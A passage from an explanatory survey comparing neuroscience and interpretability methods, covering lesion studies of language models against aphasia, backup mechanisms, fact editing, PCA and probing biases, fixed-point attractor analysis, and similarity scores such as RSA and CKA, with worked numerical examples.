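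Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network, by finding circuits for ten tasks in five models, using patching instead of zeroing. Each circuit had to recover at least 85% of the full model's performance on its task. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The other five required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections both share divided by the number that appear in either.

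If models had one network for linguistic form, as the brain seems to, the circuits for the first five tasks should overlap heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between them and the circuits for knowledge and reasoning. Both are well above chance, since two random sets of 1% of the connections would overlap by about 0.005. Differences in circuit size lower both figures. For example, circuits with 0.71% and 3% of the connections, the average sizes for two of the tasks, can't overlap by more than 0.24.

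Hanna and colleagues got a different answer when they measured how well each circuit performed on the other tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind, either linguistic form or knowledge and reasoning, than on tasks of the other kind. The two kinds of ability therefore seem to be partly separate in the models, without either being confined to one place.

### Do damaged models make the mistakes of patients?

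A drop in a test score shows that a lesion did harm, but you can learn more about what went wrong from the kind of mistake. In Broca's aphasia, speech is typically halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but hard to understand. Several teams have compared such mistakes with those of damaged language models, and the teams disagree about how similar they are.

Roll and colleagues damaged five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. This gave 2,528 lesions and 112,426 answers. Another language model, Gemini, checked every answer for 21 symptoms from a clinical test adapted to text. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, a sixth of them from people without aphasia. These are some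 of the symptoms:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The overall rates depend partly on how much damage the researchers chose to do. The repetition loops arose partly because the models always produced the most probable next word. The combinations of symptoms are better evidence. In a smaller set of texts labelled by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia, compared with none of the 255 from models.

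Like earlier researchers, Roll and colleagues found lesions whose effects looked more like one type of aphasia than another, but they concluded that these coarse matches hide large differences between damaged models and patients. If aphasia followed from the structure of language itself, the models should show the same patterns as patients. Since they don't, the patterns in people probably depend a lot on how the human brain is organised.

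The lesions did reveal some organisation in the models. Damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately, led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers. Damage to attention affected fluency and the forms of words relatively more. The difference was modest but appeared in all five models, and it remained when the researchers replaced weights with their average instead of zero. In one model, the targeted lesions made answers shorter and less varied, while removing the same number of random weights did not.

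*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that produce aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles", which are failures no patient would produce, such as stray brackets and endless loops. They added the last category because human experts had judged the output of earlier lesioning methods to be scrambles.

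The models had to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and the target types were aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. The search first zeroed each attention head alone, a head being one of the separate units in an attention layer that each combine information differently. It ranked the heads by how aphasic the answer became, then removed them in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restored every head whose removal wasn't needed to stay above 0.5.

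The search reached its target in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models, and the other 12 ended in scrambles. On the seven older models, it succeeded in 38 of 42 cases, while eight other methods succeeded in between 2 and 25. The best two of those methods, with 23 and 25, also used the classifier to guide their search. Experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

The search found lesions that produced aphasic answers, but they don't seem to isolate separate language functions. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. A patient with Broca's aphasia has it across different speaking tasks, but on other prompts the damaged models showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 cases, though their language was still worse than before the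 damage.

Steering worked better than lesioning. The researchers averaged a model's activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added this difference, the aphasia direction, to the activity of an undamaged model. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. So the models seem to represent something about each type of aphasia as a pattern across many units rather than in a set of removable heads. Trying to reverse the lesions was much less informative. Removing the aphasia direction from a damaged model changed the answer in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were scrambled, and removing a random direction changed almost as many answers.

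The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Roll and colleagues sampled lesions systematically to see what effects they usually have, while the later study searched for lesions that pass a test. Because there are hundreds of attention heads to combine, such a search can find lesions that produce an aphasic answer even in a system with nothing like Broca's area, so the systematic sample is better evidence of how the models work.

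### From a model's errors to a patient's brain

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They propose human brain damage as the independent standard that interpretability lacks. They took one model with 13 billion weights and added noise to between 10% and 90% of the weights in a single layer:

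new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

The damaged model named pictures and completed sentences from clinical tests. The researchers had already trained a regression on stroke patients that uses the proportions of six kinds of error to predict how badly each of 24 brain regions is damaged. Of the 410 patients in their database, only 214 had usable data for the naming test and 184 for the sentences. The researchers fed the model's errors into this regression to get an imaginary brain lesion, then compared it with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's.

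The imaginary lesion resembled those patients' lesions more than it did random patients' lesions in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentences, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

Even a much larger gain wouldn't show that the model is organised like a brain. The regression was trained on these same patients to match errors with lesions. Any set of error rates that resembles a patient's will tend to make it predict a lesion like that patient's, whether the errors come from a language model or are generated at random. The baseline used random patients, so it doesn't rule this out. Made-up error rates would be a better control.

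Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In people, mistakes of meaning and mistakes of sound go with damage to different pathways, and the model's errors led to the same division, but the regression may simply have inherited it from the patients. They also found that the damaged model made far fewer mistakes of sound than patients do, probably because it works with whole words and word fragments instead of assembling speech sounds. (Two of the authors part-own companies that hold patents on the method.)

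The studies also disagree about which layers matter. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five of 40 layers were fairly robust and that mistakes of meaning were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20. Roll and colleagues found that the earliest layers were the most important on average, and that damage beyond about 70% of the way through the network had almost no effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* summarises a third study, in which damage to early layers stopped a model from answering at all. The studies used models of different sizes and different kinds of lesions, so it is not yet clear which layers correspond to which type of mistake, or whether any general rule exists.

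### Lesions judged by a brain scan

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how lesions affect a model's ability to predict brain activity, rather than looking for aphasic mistakes. They used scans from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their own language.

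Researchers took six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and trained copies of each further on novels in three languages. They scored each weight by its size times the total size of its gradients during this training. Then they zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest scores across all three languages. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60.32% on average, and by much less when they zeroed random weights instead.

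This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lesion ruined the model's ability to predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, and in one Qwen model it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random from that model's vocabulary would give about 150,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of brain prediction may reflect this general collapse, and suggest comparing lesions that harm the model's language equally.

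Their other lesions are more informative. Removing the 1% of weights most specific to one language left the model working, and weakened predictions most for native speakers of that language. This is close to a double dissociation, and general damage doesn't easily explain it. But the separation wasn't complete, because lesions specific to English or French affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers. The result is also about what the predictions depend on, so it doesn't show that the brain has matching parts.

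### Backups hide what a part does

A part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two units each output 1, and a later unit adds their outputs but caps the sum at 1. Ablating either unit alone has no effect, but ablating both reduces the later unit's output to zero. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither does anything.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed pairs of units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. This did more harm than the combined harm from removing each unit separately, as can happen when units act as backups for each other. Testing every pair is easy in a layer of 20 units, but the 131,072 units of Llama 3 8B form about 8.6 billion pairs, and a backup may involve more than two units. Larger models may also have more backups. When Roll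 and colleagues tested a model with seven billion weights, removing a component from any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once.

In the digit network, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suspect that training had made the network worse at a few digits in order to get many others right. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) also found small improvements when they removed random fractions of each component from networks that find and label objects in photographs. They made 100 random draws for each amount removed. In the oldest of their three networks, removing half of one attention component lowered the score for locating objects by 39 points. Removing half of another hardly changed that score and slightly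 improved the labels. A better score after an ablation doesn't mean that the part had no function, because it may have been helping with something else.

Brains have backup components too, and they also reorganise after damage. Recovery from a stroke can take months. The patients in Fridriksson and colleagues' study were all in the chronic stage, so their mistakes reflected both the damage and any reorganisation since. The language model was tested without retraining. It would be fairer to compare it with patients in the first days after a stroke, or to retrain it before the test. When Meyes and colleagues retrained a large image classifier after removing up to 80% of the filters in a layer, it recovered most of the lost accuracy within one round.

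### Repairs within a single pass

Language models can also compensate for a removed part without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a model was recalling facts, and found that another layer partly compensated during the same forward pass. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training and so encourages a network to learn backups.

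They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next word. This can make a part look less important than it is, even though no other part takes over its work. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the score for "Paris", other layers add 2 in total, and a late layer always subtracts half the sum. The final score is 3. Without the layer that added 4, the late layer subtracts 1 from the remaining 2, and the final score is 1. The score falls by only 2, although the removed layer had contributed 4.

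To check whether removing a part changes what later layers do, researchers can compare the part's direct contribution to the output with the total effect of removing it. If the two differ, later layers have changed what they do. This comparison is easier to make in a language model, where each layer adds its output to a running total, than in a brain.

Briefly silencing a brain region can also make it seem more important than it is. In 2015, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted a skill that largely survived the region's permanent removal. The sudden silencing had apparently upset other regions, which had time to recover after a permanent lesion but not during a brief silencing. An ablation in a language model is always sudden in this way, so it can exaggerate a part's importance by disturbing later layers, or hide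 its importance when those layers compensate.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If a lesion or a similar test shows where a network stores a fact, changing the network there should change its answer. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tested this in 2022. They added noise to the words that named a subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activity in one place at a time. The fact seemed to be stored in the places where this brought the right answer back. Editing the weights there could make the model give a new answer.

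*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, challenges the link between finding where a fact is stored and editing it there. When they compared layers, the strength of the evidence that a layer stored a fact was a poor guide to whether editing that layer would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. A successful edit alone doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger, or that the chosen place is necessary or the best one.

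Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, first 3 and then 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 3. Doubling either weight raises the output to 6, so getting 6 by doubling the second weight doesn't show that the 3 was stored there. Ablation can't distinguish the two weights either, since setting either to zero makes the output zero. Which weight is doubled still matters if other facts pass through the second one, because doubling it would change those as well.

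Doctors have long treated brain disorders at sites other than the original damage. Parkinson's disease kills cells in the substantia nigra, but surgeons often relieve its symptoms by placing electrodes in another structure, the subthalamic nucleus. This works because the two structures belong to the same circuit, so its success isn't evidence that the disease began in the subthalamic nucleus.

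## Do the main patterns in a network's activity reveal its computation?

Tuning curves and most ablations deal with one part of a network at a time. When researchers have recorded thousands of units, they often look for the main patterns of activity across all of them. The usual method in both fields is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in activation space along which the activity varies most.

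### The assumption behind PCA

A hypothetical network classifies photographs by whether they were taken by day and whether they contain a cat. Its last hidden layer has two units, and the four kinds of photograph are equally common.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, cat | 9 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| Day, no cat | 7 | 9 | 16 | −2 |
| Night, cat | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
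| Night, no cat | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

The network answers "day" if the sum is above 10 and "cat" if the difference is above 0, so it is always right about both.

PCA first subtracts each unit's average activation, which is 5 for both units. It then finds the first component, the direction with the highest variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. Both units rise together along this direction, and the variance is 18. The second component is at right angles to the first, so one unit rises while the other falls, and the variance is only 2. The first component therefore explains 90% of the variance, and its value depends only on whether it is day.

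Researchers commonly keep just enough components to explain some fixed share of the variance. With a threshold of 90%, they would keep one component here. A plot of it would show two clusters, day and night, and nothing about the cat. PCA has correctly found the pattern that varies most, but that pattern may not be the one that most affects the network's behaviour.

Other methods rely on the same assumption. RSA based on distances between activity patterns gives this network a score of 0.998 against a network that detects only daylight and −0.44 against one that detects only cats, although it detects both equally well. The matrix factorisation that found the microprocessor's clock has a similar bias, because it is fitted to reproduce as much of the activity as possible with a few components.

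### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether real training produces such lopsided networks. In their basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 numbers, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four others were 1, which can't be decided by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs to a threshold. A small network learned both features perfectly, even for lists it had never seen.

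The researchers then used regression to predict the activations in the last hidden layer from the value of each feature alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what these results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Yet the output layer performed the same simple linear classification for both. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature mostly responded more to the easy one.

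When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still always got the easy feature right, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. In networks that had to learn additional easy features, the hard one appeared in later components.

The hard feature's signal was small, but the network used it. Lampinen and colleagues calculated how the expected activity differs when a feature is present rather than absent, then added that difference to the network's activity or subtracted it. They could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, just as swapping a 9 and a 7 is enough to make the cat disappear in the two-unit network.

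### Why easy features take up more room

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one slowly. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap between them narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1:

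| X | Y | First way: at least one | First way: both | Second way: only X | Second way: only Y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first way subtracts "both" from "at least one", so it treats the two middle rows as identical. The second adds "only X" to "only Y", so it treats the top and bottom rows as identical. Each discards information that the other keeps, so nobody could convert either pattern into the other. A large network can mix several such methods, spreading the computation over many directions that a regression on the final answer would miss.

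To allow for this, the researchers ran the regression on all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, so that any intermediate step using only those inputs would count. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together therefore seem to explain the bias, at least in this network.

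Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than features present in half of them. Some of this difference arises because a yes-or-no feature present 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present half the time. The rarer feature would therefore explain less variance even if the network represented both equally strongly.

The bias doesn't always favour easy features. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. ResNets, a common kind of image network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. With three objects in the picture and simpler questions, they again favoured colour and texture. So a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that weakly represented features are the hard ones.

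All of these networks learned by gradient descent, and nobody has shown that brains favour easy features in the same way. But brains also have strong signals that can hide weaker ones. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of an animal's movements, which can drive much of its neural activity. Variance is therefore a risky measure of importance in both brains and artificial networks.

### What happens to comparisons

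The same imbalance affects comparisons between networks. When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. In the 2025 paper, a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to networks with only the easy feature and very different from networks with only the hard one.

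A related problem affects encoding models, which researchers often judge against a noise ceiling, or how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people compute the same feature in different ways, this ceiling will be too low, and a model could reach it without computing the feature at all. In Lampinen and colleagues' simulations, networks trained on hard tasks matched networks trained on several easy tasks better than they matched each other.

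### Computing on encrypted numbers

A computation can be even better hidden than this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A simple cipher that works only for addition shows the idea. To encrypt a number, add a secret random key and keep the last two digits:

- 12 with key 57 becomes 69.
- 30 with key 85 becomes 115, which is shortened to 15.
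- The computer adds 69 and 15 and gets 84.
- The keys add up to 142, which is shortened to 42, and 84 − 42 = 42, the sum of 12 and 30.

The computer has added 12 and 30, but someone who saw only the encrypted values 69, 15 and 84 would learn nothing about those numbers. If the keys were new each time, recording more additions wouldn't help. Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can do any calculation on encrypted numbers. Lampinen and colleagues use these schemes to show that a system can compute systematically even if its visible states aren't straightforwardly related to what it computes.

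This proves that such a system is possible, but it doesn't show that any brain or trained network resembles one. People design encryption to resist analysis, and homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Brains and trained networks are probably under pressure to use simpler formats, which may be one reason why researchers often find similar representations in different systems. Still, the example shows that a system can use a variable that a probe can't find.

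Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop studying representations. The easy features that PCA found in their networks did affect behaviour, and the network that learned both features had activity similar to that of the easy-only networks because it was partly doing the same computation. Strong representation also affected new classifiers trained on a network's activations. When both features were good predictors of the label, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

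They doubt that this kind of analysis can lead to complete understanding, and they worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the signals that are easiest to detect. They propose listing everything a system can do and checking whether the known representations account for each behaviour. In the two-unit network, someone who knew that it could detect cats would notice that the day-night component didn't explain this ability. Nobody has such a list for an animal or a language model.

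### Decodable but unused

A feature with little variance can be important, and a feature that a probe reads perfectly can be irrelevant, like the brightness comparison in unit B of the two-pixel network. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, therefore distinguishes three claims about a probe:

1. It works on new data of the same kind.
2. It still works, without retraining, when researchers deliberately change the scene.
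3. Shifting the activity along the probe's direction changes the behaviour as predicted.

If a red mug was the only target object in the training data, a probe could pass the first test just by reading out the mug's position. The second test would reveal this, but only the third checks whether the model uses the information.

Probes often fail the third test. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly updating an internal state. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzle from that state. But removing the probes' directions affected performance only weakly, or about as much as removing random directions did.

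It would be natural to conclude that the network ignores these facts, but the probe may have picked the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how. For each principal component of the activity, a linear regression probe chooses the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

An ordinary probe has no penalty on large weights, so it can rely on a component that barely varies. For example, one component that the network uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6 with the probe's target, while a useless one has a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.4 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the useless component. Ridge regression adds a penalty, and with a penalty of 0.1 the weights become 0.39 and 0.01.

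They tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, which can complete "was born in 19" with a plausible decade. They took the activity for one person, replaced its value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade, and measured how far the model's answer was from the second person's decade. The average squared error was 13.7 for the ordinary probe, the same as without any intervention, and 7.1 for the ridge probe. A method that searches for the direction with the right effect on the output got 6.4. The ordinary probe was still the best of the three at predicting the birth year from the data used to fit it.

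The useful directions had much more variance than the ordinary probe's direction. This need not contradict the experiments with easy and hard features, because a weak signal can be either noise or a hard feature that the network needs, and variance alone doesn't distinguish them. Too large a penalty could hide a weak but important signal. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than how well the probe decodes.

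### When the interventions mislead

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probing with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, provides the final answer.

In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but replacing the object's token in a one-object image with the token of an identical object in the same place in a two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

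The middle-layer token influenced the count but did not encode it accurately. When Huang and Chang patched the token from an image with four objects into an image with one, the answer rose only to 2. A researcher who used only patching might conclude that the token contains the count.

Patching a part of the network that matters can also have no effect. The CLS token contained the count by the middle layers, but patching it had no effect until the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing information from other tokens into it. If so, those layers would have overwritten the patched value, and the lack of an effect would be weak evidence about whether the network normally uses that count.

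Lampinen and colleagues describe two more problems. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by using PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the features those methods miss. A strong intervention can also hide the effects of other causes. If a network says "cat" whenever its evidence from ears and whiskers adds up to more than 1, a huge increase in the ear signal will always produce "cat", and a researcher could wrongly infer that whiskers don't matter.

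### Finding the states where a network comes to rest

One way of analysing whole patterns of activity has worked well on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for fixed points, states in which the activity would stay if nothing disturbed it. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on its task and collect states that it passes through.
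2. From each of these, search for nearby states where the activity changes as slowly as possible, by minimising half the squared speed.
3. Around each state found this way, replace the network's equations with a linear approximation.
4. Use this approximation to work out in which directions a small disturbance would fade, persist or grow.

They illustrate it with a system of two variables:

- speed of x = (1 − x²) × y
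- speed of y = x/2 − y

Both speeds are zero at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). Disturbances around the first two points fade, so these points are attractors. Around (0, 0), a disturbance fades in one direction and grows in another, so this point is a saddle. From (0.2, 0.1), x rises at 0.096 and the system ends up at (1, 0.5). From (−0.2, −0.1), it goes to the other attractor. The system can therefore store one yes-or-no answer, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the states that lead to one attractor and those that lead to the other. Running the system from a typical state would find the attractors but not the saddle, so the second step is needed.

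Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Input pulses could switch each bit on or off. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the rest were saddles between the attractors, but two had no obvious use. To check that the network used a saddle, they made an input pulse gradually stronger. The activity came closer to the saddle and then switched to the other memory.

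The method doesn't depend on a particular learning rule. One training procedure changed only the output weights, which fed back into the network, and another changed all the weights. Fixed points explained both kinds of network.

### A line that counts good and bad words

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to networks that process reviews one word at a time and classify them as positive or negative. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the networks' activity, far more than in untrained networks, even though the activity of single units looked very complicated.

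The researchers found about 500 fixed points in each network, arranged roughly along a line. Positive words such as "great" pushed the activity towards one end of the line, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Between pushes, the activity stayed roughly where it was. This arrangement, called a line attractor, let the network keep a running total of positive and negative words.

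The linear approximation shows how long the total lasts. If a disturbance shrinks to 0.999 of its size with each word, 84% of it is left after 175 words, the average length of a review in one of the data sets. At 0.99, only 17% is left. The slowest-fading pattern in the network shrank to about 0.999 of its size with each word and the next two to about 0.99, so mainly one pattern could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

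PCA worked well here partly because the task has a single output that depends on accumulated evidence. The researchers also went beyond PCA. For example, they correctly predicted that the line would point in the same direction as the output weights and that the activity would settle quickly if the words stopped. Nearly all combinations of four network designs and three data sets gave the same overall result.

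The explanation is incomplete, though. The linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and these errors built up until it classified reviews much less accurately than the network did. Counting words also ignores their order, so it can't explain how a network processes "not bad". A word-counting model classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly and one of the networks 95.1%, so the line attractor may explain most of the performance but not the part that depends on word order.

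*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines how networks handle words that modify the sentiment of other words. In a simplified task, "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. Trained networks again had a line attractor, along with activity patterns that faded faster and handled these modifiers.

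Related structures appear in other tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how networks that sort text into three categories accumulate evidence on a triangle instead of a line, and how networks with more categories use higher-dimensional versions. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* reports that networks that judge causes have a separate line for each question. These lines are usually approximate, with some drift or curvature. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines line and ring attractors exactly, using low-dimensional surfaces that attract nearby activity.

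### False attractors from a few neurons

Fixed-point analysis needs the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. Neuroscientists instead train a model to imitate recorded neurons, then analyse the model. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

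Two of the circuits added up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a chain in which each pattern of activity passes the signal on to the next. If each pattern holds the signal for 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 patterns can hold it for about a second.

The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard five-dimensional model to the recordings. The model reproduced the recordings from both circuits very well, but it also indicated a line attractor in both, which was wrong for the chain. Five dimensions are too few for a long chain, so the model could produce a long memory only through a pattern that sustains itself.

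A common test compares how long the slowest pattern lasts with how long the next slowest lasts. The score is the number of times the second duration must double to equal the first, and neuroscientists have taken scores above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both circuits scored above 6, meaning the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The method generally recovered a line attractor when the circuit really was one, so either mechanism would be expected to produce a high score. In nonlinear circuits, several other fitting methods also produced stable states or repeating cycles that didn't exist.

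This problem comes from recording too few neurons and fitting too simple a model, not from how the system learned. Researchers can avoid it in an artificial network by recording every unit and using its actual equations, so fixed-point analysis is more reliable in artificial networks than in brains. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that very sparse recordings can give highly variable reconstructions even if researchers know the equations and the relevant weights of the recorded neurons.

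Recovery does work under better conditions. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), a network trained on another network's noisy activity recovered that network's oscillation and, in a different task, its approximate ring attractor. Knowing some of the wiring also helps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons drives another. A model fitted without wiring information largely missed this connection and relied on false feedback within the second group. A model fitted with a list of the existing connections, but not their strengths, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths.

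Repeating the fit from different random starting values is a weaker safeguard, because the same error can recur. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a model of mouse frontal cortex during the pause before the animal licks left or right. The model predicted the animal's choice well and supported an earlier theory that the activity settles into one of two stable states. But it also had a fixed point that appeared to be an error, and this point was found consistently across starting values.

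Trained networks can serve as a control. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* reports many slowly fading patterns in the prefrontal cortex, whereas a perfect line attractor has one. Some of the extra patterns could have come from fitting a linear model to a curved line attractor. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a network that was trained on the task and had a curved line attractor. They found several slowly fading patterns, but far fewer than in the cortex, so the curve alone probably doesn't explain why the cortex has so many.

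Experimenters can also disturb the activity and see whether it recovers as the model predicts. Activity in a line attractor should stay at its new position after a push along the line, while in a chain the effect of a push should travel through the remaining stages and then disappear. Qian and colleagues cite recent experiments in which Daniel O'Shea, Lea Duncker and others used light to disturb neurons in the motor cortex of primates. Models with unrestricted connections predicted the responses poorly, but models restricted to a few patterns of connectivity captured how quickly the activity returned to its usual range.

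## Do similarity scores show that two networks, or a network and a brain, compute alike?

When researchers can't work out how a brain area computes something, they often look for an artificial network with similar activity and treat it as a model of that area. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the similarity score measures. The comparisons with V1 scored similarity with RSA and encoding models. Research on artificial networks more often uses CKA, which is closely related to RSA.

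### Three scores for one pair of networks

Suppose two networks see four pictures. Each network has one unit that responds to vehicles and one that responds to large things:

| Picture | First network: vehicle, large | Second network: vehicle, large |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Horse | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Scooter | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Truck | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

RSA starts by measuring how far apart each network places every pair of pictures. Here the measure is ordinary straight-line distance:

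| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and horse | 3 | 4 |
| Mouse and scooter | 4 | 3 |
| Mouse and truck | 5 | 5 |
| Horse and scooter | 5 | 5 |
| Horse and truck | 4 | 3 |
| Scooter and truck | 3 | 4 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns. Both columns average 4. Subtracting 4 from every distance, multiplying the resulting differences across each row and adding the products gives 2. The squared differences in each column add up to 4, so the correlation is 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.5. RSA doesn't match units in one network with units in the other, so it can compare systems of any size. Many studies replace straight-line distance with one minus the correlation between two activity patterns.

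CKA works on the activations themselves. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, YᵀX has 12 and 12 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 16 and 9, YᵀY has 9 and 16, and all other entries are zero. CKA is therefore 288 / 337, or 0.85.

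An encoding model predicts each unit of the second network (or each neuron or voxel of a brain) as a weighted sum of the first network's units. Multiplying the first network's vehicle unit by 0.75 and its other unit by 1.33 reproduces the second network exactly, so the score is 1. With real data, researchers fit the weights on some images, usually with a penalty on large weights, and test the predictions on other images.

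So the same two networks score 0.5, 0.85 or 1. The scores differ because each one ignores different changes to a network:

| Change to the first network | RSA | CKA | Encoding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put its units in a different order | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Double every activation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rotate the activity patterns, so that units mix | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
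| Double the activation of one unit | Counts | Counts | Ignores |
| Add a unit that the second network lacks | Counts | Counts | Ignores |

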